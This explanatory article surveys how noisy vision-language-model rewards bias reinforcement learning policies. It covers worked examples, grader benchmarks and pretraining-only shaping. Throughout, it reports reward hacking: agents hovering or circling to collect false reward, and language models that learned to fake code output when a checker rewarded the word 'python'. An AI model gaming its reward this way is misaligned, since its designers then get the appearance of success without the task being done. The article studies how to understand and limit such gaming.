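# Noisy shaped rewards in reinforcement learning: how they bias the learned policy, and how pretraining-only use limits the bias

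## Rewards, shaping and the two phases of training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

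In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained agents on "Pick Up Cup", a task from the robot benchmark RLBench in which a simulated arm has to pick up a cup. The agent observes camera images. Each action consists of four numbers, three that move the gripper through space and one that opens or closes it. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The task reward defines what the designer wants, and its simplest version here is 1 when the arm lifts the cup and 0 at every other step.

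The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching the reward sooner gives a higher return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

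An agent doesn't know these values and has to estimate them. The part that does so is the critic, and the combination of a policy with a critic is an actor-critic method. In its basic form it repeats four steps:

1. The policy picks action a in state s, and the environment returns reward r and next state s′.
2. The critic computes a target, r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what follows.
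3. It subtracts its earlier estimate V(s) from the target. The difference, δ, is positive when the step went better than expected.
4. The critic moves V(s) towards the target, and the policy makes action a more likely if δ was positive and less likely if it was negative.

Many agents also keep a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them again in random batches. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The stored reward is the one in force when the agent took the step, so if the designer later changes the reward, older entries still hold the old one.

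### Why a success-only reward is hard to learn from

Murphy gives the example of a simple learner in a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 beyond the far end and γ = 0.9. All action values start at zero. In the first episode the learner reaches the goal by chance, and only the value of the final move changes, to 1. In the second episode the value of the move before it rises to 0.9, and in the third the value of the move before that rises to 0.81. The values spread back one square per episode, starting only after the first success. The first success comes soon in a corridor, but a gripper that moves at random above a table hardly ever closes around a cup. Until it does, a critic that started at zero produces a δ of zero at every step.

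Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish two kinds of sparse reward. A reward can be sparse in space, because few actions earn much of it, or in time, because it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. In their model, the agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a reward that depends on where it ends up, falling off as a bell curve around a target. Far from the target, the curve is almost flat, so the agent gets little indication of which way to move. Learning time then grows roughly as e^(E/2)/E, where E is the square of the starting distance, measured in target widths. By that approximation, an agent that starts five widths away needs about a thousand times as long as one that starts three widths away. Dividing the same motion into more time steps does not change this learning time. Temporal sparsity only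 adds a further phase, in which an agent that already reaches the target straightens its path.

The agent in this simple model fixes the whole motion in advance and learns separate parameters for each time step, so the results should not be used to estimate how long a real arm would take. They do suggest that the cup task is hard more because the region where a grasp succeeds is small than because the reward is delayed.

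A shaped reward is a denser reward given for apparent progress, such as bringing the gripper closer to the cup, so the agent can earn some reward before it completes the task. Writing one by hand takes expert knowledge and much tuning. This is one reason researchers have turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images or video together with text. A VLM can score how well each camera image matches a sentence such as "pick up the cup".

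A designer can use such a score in two ways. The first is to add it to the task reward R as a shaped reward F, train the agent on R + F, and still judge the agent on R alone. The second is to replace R with F, so the agent never receives the task reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) strictly distinguishes the two and calls only the first "reward shaping", whereas Adeniji and colleagues also call a reward "shaped" when a VLM's score is the whole reward.

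Adding a shaped reward to the task reward does not by itself prevent bias in the learned policy. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Bahrpeyma recounts, an agent on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it. Potential-based shaping avoids this under certain assumptions by adding only the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, but a raw VLM score used as a reward has no such guarantee.

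### Random error, fixed error and the wrong quantity

People who work with learned rewards often call them noisy, and the word covers faults with very different consequences.

Random error is the mildest kind. A flickering sensor, for example, might add a new random amount to each reward, zero on average and unrelated to anything the arm does. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for REINFORCE, a basic method that runs a number of complete attempts and shifts the policy in the direction that tended to raise the return. They proved that random error leaves this direction correct on average. Individual estimates of the direction vary more, but the upper bound they derived for the added variance halves when the number of attempts doubles.

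When the reward is either 0 or 1, a false positive rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative withholds reward from behaviour that does. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies on language models, if errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the useful signal is multiplied by J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). With rates of 20% and 30%, J is 0.5, and by the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) training then takes about twice as many steps to reach the same result. Experiments partly support this. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 72% on a mathematics test after experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of its training questions, against 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and training should, in theory, only be slower. Agents that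 choose the action with the highest estimated value also tend to overestimate that value, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

A fixed error recurs every time the agent returns to the same state. For example, a gripper beside the cup may look, from the camera's angle, as if it is holding the cup, so the score is too high every time. The agent now trains on r + b(s, a), where b is the error for that state and action. For this case, Timor and colleagues split the expected squared error of the policy's update into two terms: the scatter divided by the number of attempts, and a term that depends on how the expected total of b changes with the policy. More attempts shrink only the first term. An error that adds the same amount to every step of a fixed-length episode is harmless, because the agent can't gain more from it by changing its behaviour. The error does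 damage only if b is larger for some behaviours than for others and the agent can find those behaviours.

Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". The share of problems the trained model solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

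The third fault is measuring the wrong quantity correctly. A sensor may report the distance between gripper and cup perfectly when the designer wanted the cup lifted. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark with this fault, where the checker tests only whether the predicted labels are right. Models trained on it listed labels instead of working out the rule behind them, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. This fault affects the agent in the same way as a fixed error, since both add some b(s, a) to the reward the designer intended. They need different repairs, because a more accurate scorer removes a fixed error but doesn't help if it still measures the wrong quantity.

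Adeniji and colleagues call their VLM's score "noisy, albeit shaped", and when they plotted it over an expert's successful episode, the curve was jagged. But their VLM is frozen, so its weights stay the same while the agent trains. The score depends only on the images and the sentence, so the same images and sentence get the same wrong score every time. This makes the error fixed for the agent, and the reassuring results about random error don't apply. The designer can average out some of the error by varying the lighting, background or wording, because errors tied to those details will then differ between episodes, but errors tied to the pose of the arm will remain.

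### Policy bias, slow learning and variance

Invented numbers for the cup illustrate how a fixed error can change which behaviour training favours. The discount factor γ is 0.99, lifting the cup earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the quickest lift takes 15 steps. The VLM wrongly gives a reward of 0.05 for every step the gripper spends beside the cup, which it can reach by step 10. After discounting, an agent that lifts the cup collects 0.86 for the lift and about 0.22 in false reward on the way, for a total of 1.08. An agent that hovers beside the cup forever collects about 4.5. Training on the sum of the two rewards therefore favours hovering, which has a task return of zero.

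Policy bias is the task return lost because the agent trained on a reward other than the task reward. It equals J(π) − J(π′), where J is the expected return under the task reward, π is the best policy for the task reward, and π′ is the best policy for the reward the agent received. In this case it is 0.86. Timor and colleagues show that if no single reward is off by more than ε, and the agent's model of the environment is otherwise exact, the return of any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Applying this once to π and once to π′ limits the policy bias to 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, although the most any policy can lose in this task is 0.86. Such worst-case limits are typically loose. Across 525 simulated set-ups, the full bound of Timor and colleagues, which also allows for errors about the environment, exceeded the real gap by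 a median factor of about 65. These limits still show that a small error per step can add up to a large one when the agent looks far ahead.

A low task return at the end of an experiment may have causes other than policy bias. The agent may be learning the right policy slowly, in which case more training closes the gap. Decision theorists distinguish simple regret, the shortfall of the final choice, from cumulative regret, the sum of the shortfalls along the way. Slow learning mainly adds to cumulative regret, while policy bias adds to simple regret however long training lasts. The low return may also be due to chance. Identical agents that start from different random seeds can perform very differently, and Murphy warns that this makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. More runs reduce that uncertainty. Adeniji and colleagues averaged three per method, so small differences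 between their curves are weak evidence that one method is better.

These causes are harder to separate in practice than in definition, because experiments stop after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi note that under a fixed budget even random errors lower final accuracy. The comparison can also hide a real bias. If an agent trained on a success-only reward never lifts the cup within its budget, an agent trained on a biased shaped reward may well outperform it, making the measured loss negative.

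### Shaping throughout, or only in pretraining

A designer can use a noisy shaped reward throughout training, either added to the task reward or in place of it. Every update, including the last, then trains the agent on r + b. If hovering gets more of this reward than lifting, further training makes the agent better at hovering.

The alternative is to use the noisy reward only in a first phase, called pretraining. In this phase the agent receives no task reward and trains on the VLM's score, often together with a novelty bonus, which rewards it for reaching states it has rarely seen or predicts badly. The aim is to produce an agent that moves with some purpose and handles objects, even if it can't yet do any particular job. In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the designer switches the score off and trains the same agent on the task reward. LAMP, the method of Adeniji and colleagues,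 works this way, although its task reward was also dense and was computed from the simulator's exact record of the scene.

After the switch, new rewards no longer include b. With unlimited fine-tuning and thorough exploration, the agent would learn an optimal policy for the task, whatever it had learned before. But fine-tuning is short, because the purpose of pretraining is to save time there. The agent starts fine-tuning with a policy that may still favor hovering and a critic that may still assign hovering a high value. If the designer keeps the replay buffer, the old steps in it may still carry the old scores. An arm that hovers and seldom closes its gripper will also seldom earn a success-only reward, so it rarely gets the signal that would correct it. Carried-over bias is policy bias that outlasts the switch in any of these ways.

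## How a vision-language model produces a reward, and where its errors come from

The behaviours a VLM overrates depend on how it turns images and a sentence into a number. Some methods measure how well an image matches the sentence and use that score as the reward. Others show a larger model a video or a few frames and ask it to grade the robot's work.

### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest scorers use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into a vector called an embedding. During training, the networks learn to produce vectors that point in similar directions for an image and its own caption, and in less similar directions for an image and the captions of other images.

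Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward without training it any further. If F(o) is the embedding of the camera image o and L(x) is the embedding of the instruction x, the reward is their cosine similarity:

R = F(o) · L(x) / (‖F(o)‖ ‖L(x)‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

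Much of an image's embedding has nothing to do with the task, since it also reflects the floor, the lighting and the look of the robot. To remove some of this, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal. For the task "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let t, n and v be the embeddings of the task, the baseline and the camera image, each scaled to length 1. The corrected reward is:

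R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(v) + (1 − α)v − t‖²

Here proj(v) is the point closest to v on the line through n and t, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the formula reduces to cosine similarity, because ‖v − t‖² = 2 − 2v·t for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. That line may leave out something the task needs, so the designer has to tune α. Most values in between worked better than 0 or 1.

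The same researchers plotted the reward for MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. With the default graphics, which are little more than a line drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was badly shaped elsewhere. After they added realistic textures and the baseline correction, the reward rose roughly with the car's height on the slope. They attribute this to CLIP having learned mostly from realistic pictures, which makes its scores less meaningful as images become more abstract. Larger CLIP models also gave better rewards, and only the largest public one was good enough for poses such as kneeling.

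### Measuring change since the start

A single image doesn't show what the robot has done. If a cup is already on the shelf when the episode starts, the image matches "put the cup on the shelf" before the arm has moved. One remedy is to score the change in the embedding since the first image, o₁. In its simplest form, the reward at step i is the cosine similarity between F(oᵢ) − F(o₁) and L(x). Whatever looks the same in both images roughly cancels out. ZeST, one of the scorers that Adeniji and colleagues compared, works this way. But the difference still includes everything that moved, which in a robot video is mainly the arm.

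For LAMP, Adeniji and colleagues chose R3M, which has a separate network G for judging the change:

R = G(F(o₁), F(oᵢ), L(x))

G estimates how well the sentence explains what happened between the first image and the current one. R3M's developers trained G on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people with written descriptions of their actions. The training pushes G to score later images in a video higher than earlier ones, and the correct description higher than a wrong one. This makes R3M better suited to measuring progress than CLIP, which learned from separate images. But R3M learned what progress looks like from videos of human hands, and LAMP uses it to score a robot arm. Adeniji and colleagues partly allowed for this by varying the instructions to mention a hand in some and a robot in others.

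### Asking a model for a grade

Newer methods use large VLMs that read images and text and write an answer, which a program converts into a number. The designer can prompt an existing model or train it to produce rewards. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each version receives the instruction and, optionally, the first frame of the episode.

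| Version | Frames to judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | An earlier frame and the current one | +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal, −1 if the earlier one is, 0 if the answer is invalid |
| Progress | The current frame | 0, 0.1, 0.2, … or 1 |
| Completion | The current frame | 1 if the robot has fulfilled the instruction, otherwise 0 |

Wu and colleagues based the training labels on elapsed time. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labelled them 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, so a frame 30% of the way through a video counts as 30% progress. This avoids labelling every frame by hand, but it introduces an error into the reward. If an arm misses its grasp three times before it succeeds, the label keeps rising during the misses.

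Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, tried to correct this. They had a large VLM split each video into subtasks, such as reaching, grasping and placing. Every subtask then received a share of the total progress, based on its weight:

w = K × (duration of the subtask) / (duration of the episode)

K is the number of subtasks, and w is limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. Take an episode of 100 steps with subtasks of 60, 20 and 20 steps. The raw weights are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which become 1.25, 0.75 and 0.75 after the limits are applied. The long subtask therefore accounts for 45% of the progress instead of 60%. Within a subtask, progress increases with the amount of visual change between frames, so an arm that stands still gains almost nothing. But an arm that fumbles still changes the image, so this method reduces the error without removing it.

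Large models are also slow. On Wu and colleagues' hardware, a progress or completion score took about 0.35 seconds, and the contrastive version took about seven seconds because it writes out a short comparison before answering. Wu and colleagues therefore requested a new score only every ten steps and repeated it in between, so a step can earn a reward for a situation that has already passed.

### Similar words, different outcomes

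Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, described two weaknesses of cosine similarity that produce false positives.

State entanglement means that the score depends too much on shared words and too little on the state the actions lead to. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar embeddings because they differ in only one word, but their outcomes are very different. An agent that takes the wrong pill can therefore still score well.

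Composition insensitivity affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may score well as soon as it has the tool. Order may also have little effect on the score. If the instruction is to turn off the machinery and then perform maintenance, an agent that does the maintenance first performs the same actions with the same objects and may earn nearly the same reward.

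To test for both, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; and Minigrid, where the agent visits objects in a grid of rooms. They took recordings that matched their instructions and altered one half of each pair:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
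- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order in only one of them.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one part from either the recording or the instruction.

They compared these altered pairs' scores with those of matching and unrelated pairs. In all three games, the altered pairs scored high even though the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction.

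The swapped pairs and the recordings with a missing part are better evidence of composition insensitivity than the recordings that show the agent completing two tasks when the instruction mentions only one. In the two-task recordings, the agent has done what the instruction asks, so a high score is reasonable. One of the two scorers, Pixl2R, also uses only the latest frame, so it cannot detect the order of events.

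CLIP's training probably explains much of this. During training, the model can often pick the right caption for an image just by recognising the objects, because most other captions mention different ones. It seldom has to notice a "not" or distinguish "A then B" from "B then A". Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found compact sentence embeddings were largely insensitive to word order and language models handled negation badly.

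More training on the right examples did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues used about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, and included altered pairs as examples of what not to reward. The highest precision, the share of rewarded recordings that really were successes, was 0.98 in Crafter, 0.88 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.73 in Minigrid. X-CLIP, a related model pretrained on video, reached only 0.21 in Crafter and 0.17 in Minigrid.

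Even in Crafter, a precision of 0.98 did not prevent false positives once an agent was using the reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents reaching situations unlike those in the test set. Another possible cause is a higher proportion of failures during training. Suppose a scorer accepts 97% of successes and 2% of failures. If half the recordings in a test set are successes, the scorer's precision is 0.98. But if an untrained agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, only about 5% of the rewards it receives are for real successes. The scorer's error rates are the same in both cases, but during training it scores far more failures, each of which could produce a false positive.

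The scorers can also miss successes. In Minigrid, they often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, which look very different from the images used to train the VLMs.

### How accurate current graders are

Most recorded robot episodes are demonstrations by people or expert policies, so nearly all end in success. A model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from and may not learn to recognise it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) addressed this by turning successes into failures. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to putting the pepper on a shelf, which the robot had only partly done, or to cleaning the pot, which it had not done at all. They also cut videos short before the original task was finished.

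Each episode has a grade from 1 to 5 for its final state. A 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small step towards the goal, 3 partial completion, 4 completion except for one minor requirement, and 5 full completion. The benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Of these, 1,000 come from RoboArena, where people scored real robots' attempts at tasks, so the failures there are genuine. A person checked every episode in the benchmark and discarded those with unjustified grades.

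Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two they had trained on about 45,000 other episodes. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
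| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, if all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Most of the models in the table have a lower error, but even the best model's error is above 0.6. The newest general models tested are from December 2025.

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy. Lee and colleagues used the same model to help create the altered examples and to reject those whose grades it classified as wrong, so the remaining examples had already passed its own check. On RoboArena, where people assigned the grades, it ranked only fifth.

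Accuracy also varied greatly between data sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.79. A designer therefore can't tell from the average error how well a model will grade a particular robot. The average error also treats grades that are too high the same as grades that are too low, so it doesn't measure the rate of false positives.

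When Lee and colleagues left the altered examples out of training, their smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark. The error hardly changed on RoboArena, because the training data still included genuine failures from the same type of robot. This suggests that many errors come from a lack of examples of failure, and that a model doesn't learn to recognise failures on one robot from seeing them on another.

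Some mistakes would be obvious to a person. Lee and colleagues examined grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically for robotics. In one episode, the robot had to pull out a drawer but failed to grasp the handle. The drawer stayed closed, yet the model gave the robot 5 out of 5. In another episode, the robot opened the drawer and received a 2. In a third, it had to put a toy monkey on a towel and received a 5 while the monkey was still hanging above the towel.

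When the researchers asked the model to describe the failed drawer episode, it listed the objects on the table correctly. But it then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. Lee and colleagues suspect that when the visual evidence is incomplete, the model fills in what usually happens. If so, a near miss is especially likely to produce a false positive, because it looks like a success until the last moment.

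### Whether accuracy on a benchmark carries over to learning

Lee and colleagues also tested whether more accurate rewards produce better robot policies. In simulation, they trained policies on three tasks with reward models of different accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance. Most of these reward models were the same network at different stages of its training, so the result is good evidence that improving a given reward model helps, but weaker evidence about which of two unrelated reward models is better.

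They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with the success rate measured over 20 attempts.

| Reward | Placing the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The order is the same as on the benchmark. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between RoboReward and human judgement is uncertain, but the difference between 10% and 50% on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance.

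The benefit did not carry over when Wu and colleagues used RoboReward 8B to train a policy in the simulator ManiSkill3. The policy's success rate went from 55.6% to 53.4% with RoboReward, and from 55.6% to 58.9% with their own progress model. They trained only one policy per reward, so differences of a few points mean little, but RoboReward clearly gave no improvement like the one on the real arm. One possible reason is that RoboReward was trained to grade complete episodes of real robots, whereas here it scored simulated episodes every ten steps.

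### Progress scores that get the order right and the amount wrong

Scoring progress during an episode is harder than grading the result. The progress model of Wu and colleagues chose the correct one of eleven values 13.9% of the time and came within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time. Its mean error was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven values, as the training frames were, always answering 0.5 would give a mean error of only 0.273. The completion model was right in 69.4% of cases, barely more than the 69.2% before training.

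Despite these figures, the progress model's scores contain some information about which of two frames is further along, whereas a constant answer contains none. In simulated episodes from the policy before reinforcement learning, the scores ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time, judged by the simulator's own record. The clock-based labels may also partly explain the poor result, since a model that correctly detects a stalled arm loses accuracy if the label keeps rising.

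Feng and colleagues directly measured how well models' scores order the frames of an episode. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if all the frames are in the right order and about 0 if the scores are unrelated to the order. On tasks it had not seen in training, their own model, ProcVLM, reached 0.73, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.4 and 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two other specialised reward models, RoboDopamine and Robometer, reached 0.72 and 0.53. The benchmark may favour ProcVLM because it uses the same kind of subtask labels that ProcVLM learned from. RoboDopamine was given a blank image in place of one of its usual inputs.

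A model can be good at ordering progress within successful episodes and still be poor at recognising failure. Feng and colleagues also tested the models on real robot episodes that included both successes and failures. Without any examples of the new tasks, the larger version of RoboDopamine scored 0.91 for order within successful episodes but only 0.55 for telling success from failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ProcVLM scored 0.49 for order and 0.67 for telling success from failure. One successful demonstration per task raised ProcVLM's scores to 0.91 and 0.79. The score for telling success from failure matters more to a designer worried about false positives, and a benchmark that contains only successful episodes does not measure it.

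### Scores that jump during a successful episode

A perfect measure of progress would rise steadily while an expert performed the task. The jagged curve that Adeniji and colleagues plotted for LAMP shows R3M's scores. The scores from ZeST and a third scorer, InternVideo, also jumped up and down, and they followed the expert's progress less closely than R3M's did. The expert was getting closer to the goal throughout, so many of the drops penalised correct movements.

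*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that VLMs are not trained to give smooth or well-calibrated scores over consecutive robot states. A VLM may tell an open box from a closed one but score two nearly identical images inconsistently. This inconsistency matters in reinforcement learning because the agent improves by comparing similar actions, and the real differences between them are often small.

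Suppose real progress raises the score by 0.01 per step, and each state's score also has a fixed error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. When the arm takes one step in the right direction, the score falls 44% of the time. After 20 such steps, real progress has added 0.2, and the score is lower than at the start only about 0.2% of the time. The same scorer can therefore be useful for choosing which part of the table to explore but unreliable over the final centimetre of a grasp.

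When an agent adds up rewards over many steps, some of these errors average out as it moves through different states. But if it stays in one state, like the gripper hovering beside the cup, that state's error does not average out.

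## How reward errors change which policy is best

A reward error biases the finished agent only if it changes which policy earns the most reward. A large error may not change this, while a very small one can cause a policy that never does the task to earn the most.

### Errors that keep policies in order

If random errors in the reward average zero whatever the agent does, they don't change any policy's expected return. The best policy therefore stays the same, but the noise makes it harder to find.

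A yes/no reward can't have errors of this kind, because an error on a failure always raises the reward and an error on a success always lowers it. Let p be the false positive rate and n the false negative rate, and suppose both depend only on whether the agent succeeded. A success then earns 1 − n on average and a failure earns p. A policy that succeeds with probability c has an expected reward of

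p + (1 − p − n)c

The first term is the same for every policy. The second rises with c as long as p + n is below 1, so the policies keep the same ranking but the gaps between them shrink. With p = 0.3 and n = 0.5, policies that succeed 60% and 40% of the time earn average rewards of 0.42 and 0.38, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04.

If p + n equals 1, successes and failures earn the same on average and the reward carries no information. Above 1, failures earn more, and training makes the agent worse. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* gives the speed as well as the direction for GRPO, a method that has a language model write several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

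dw/dt = −η (1 − p − n) w²(1 − w)² / σ

In the accompanying experiments, a small model learned to write Python programs, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling where the formula predicts. The formula also predicts no change at w = 1, because a model that never answers correctly has no correct answers to reinforce.

Even when errors are random, false positives can do slightly more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that with 1 − p − n at 0.3, the programming model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker. The σ in the formula may explain part of the difference. When most answers are wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards more variable, which slows learning.

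The term p is harmless only because each attempt earns exactly one reward. But a robot may receive a score at every step, and success often ends the episode. If each unsuccessful step earns a false reward with probability p, an agent that never finishes has an expected discounted return of p/(1 − γ). Finishing ends the episode with a single reward that averages 1 − n. Never finishing is therefore the better policy whenever p exceeds (1 − γ)(1 − n). With γ = 0.95 and no false negatives, a false positive rate just over 5% is enough, even though 1 − p − n is still almost 0.95. Fixed-length episodes in which scoring continues after success remove this incentive.

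### Random and systematic errors in language models

Experimenters can test these ideas cleanly on language models by choosing problems with known answers and adding errors to the checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question or on what the answer contains. A frozen VLM's errors are systematic by this definition.

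Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that systematically rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark had a similar effect. The models stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50. Progress then stalled, because a model can't learn which answers are better when they all earn the same reward. In the same experiments, the trigger word "python" almost wiped out a model's ability to do arithmetic, while accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger. The models' answers explain this difference. A model that opens with "Certainly!" can still do the sum, but the model rewarded for "python" learned to write code and make up the code's output instead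 of doing the working that had produced correct answers.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would follow. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers asymmetrically around the correct value caused a collapse, while a symmetric version that made strictly more errors caused only a plateau.

### A corridor with one wrongly rewarded spot

A small example shows when a fixed error changes the best policy. An agent stands in a corridor. Reaching the goal, 10 steps to the right, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A spot called X, 2 steps to the left, is irrelevant to the task, but the scorer wrongly gives a reward of b each time the agent steps onto it or stays there. The discount factor is 0.95.

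If the agent walks straight to the goal, the reward arrives on the tenth step and is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.630. If it walks to X and stays, it collects b from the second step onwards:

b(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.95b / 0.05 = 19b

Parking at X is the better policy when 19b exceeds 0.630, that is, when b exceeds about 0.033. A false reward one-thirtieth the size of the real one is enough to change which policy is best. Raising b from 0.033 to 0.034 switches the best policy from one that loses no task return to one that loses all of it.

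For an agent already at X, an even smaller b makes staying the best choice. The goal is 12 steps away from X and worth 0.569, while staying is worth 20b, so staying is better once b exceeds 0.028. With b = 0.03, an agent at the starting point should walk to the goal, but one that wanders to X during early exploration should stay there.

Suppose X gives its false reward b only once per episode. The agent can collect b on the second step, turn around and reach the goal on step 14. This is worth 0.95b + 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.95b + 0.513, which exceeds 0.630 only when b is above about 0.123. The false reward therefore has to be almost four times as large as before to change the best policy. If it does, the agent still reaches the goal, but four steps later, and the policy bias is 0.117 instead of 0.630.

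### A limit on the loss

If rewards are never off by more than e, the policy bias is at most 2e/(1 − γ). This limit also covers rewards that a designer adds on purpose. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) applies it to a bonus that an Atari agent gets for choosing actions common in its own best episodes.

A wrong policy can score best only if the reward errors make up for the task return it loses. The errors can raise the wrong policy's return by up to e/(1 − γ) and lower the right policy's return by as much, so the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). If all the errors are false positives, they can only raise returns, and the limit halves to e/(1 − γ). It also halves if all the errors are false negatives, so by this measure neither kind is more dangerous. In the corridor, at the value of b where parking becomes best, the halved limit is 0.66 and the actual loss is 0.630,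 so the limit can be close to the actual loss.

The limit loses its force when the agent looks far ahead. The table applies it to the corridor for several discount factors.

| Discount factor | Return from walking to the goal | Smallest b that makes parking best | Limit on the loss if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.043 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.630 | 0.033 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.0092 | 2 |
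| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.00099 | 20 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the loss is more than twice what the agent can earn, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the goal's value, the designer would have to keep every error below 0.0005. A tighter proof would not remove the problem, because the false reward needed to make parking best also shrinks as the horizon grows. At 0.99, an error of 0.01 is enough to make the agent park and never complete the task.

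The limit overstates the danger of errors that can't recur. If the agent can collect the erroneous reward from X only once, it adds at most b to any policy's return, so the loss can't exceed b however far ahead the agent looks. The size of a single error is therefore a poor guide to the possible damage unless the designer also knows how often the agent can collect it.

### Paying for progress but not charging for retreat

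An agent can learn to gain reward by repeating a loop even when every measurement is correct. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles and collected reward for about half of each lap.

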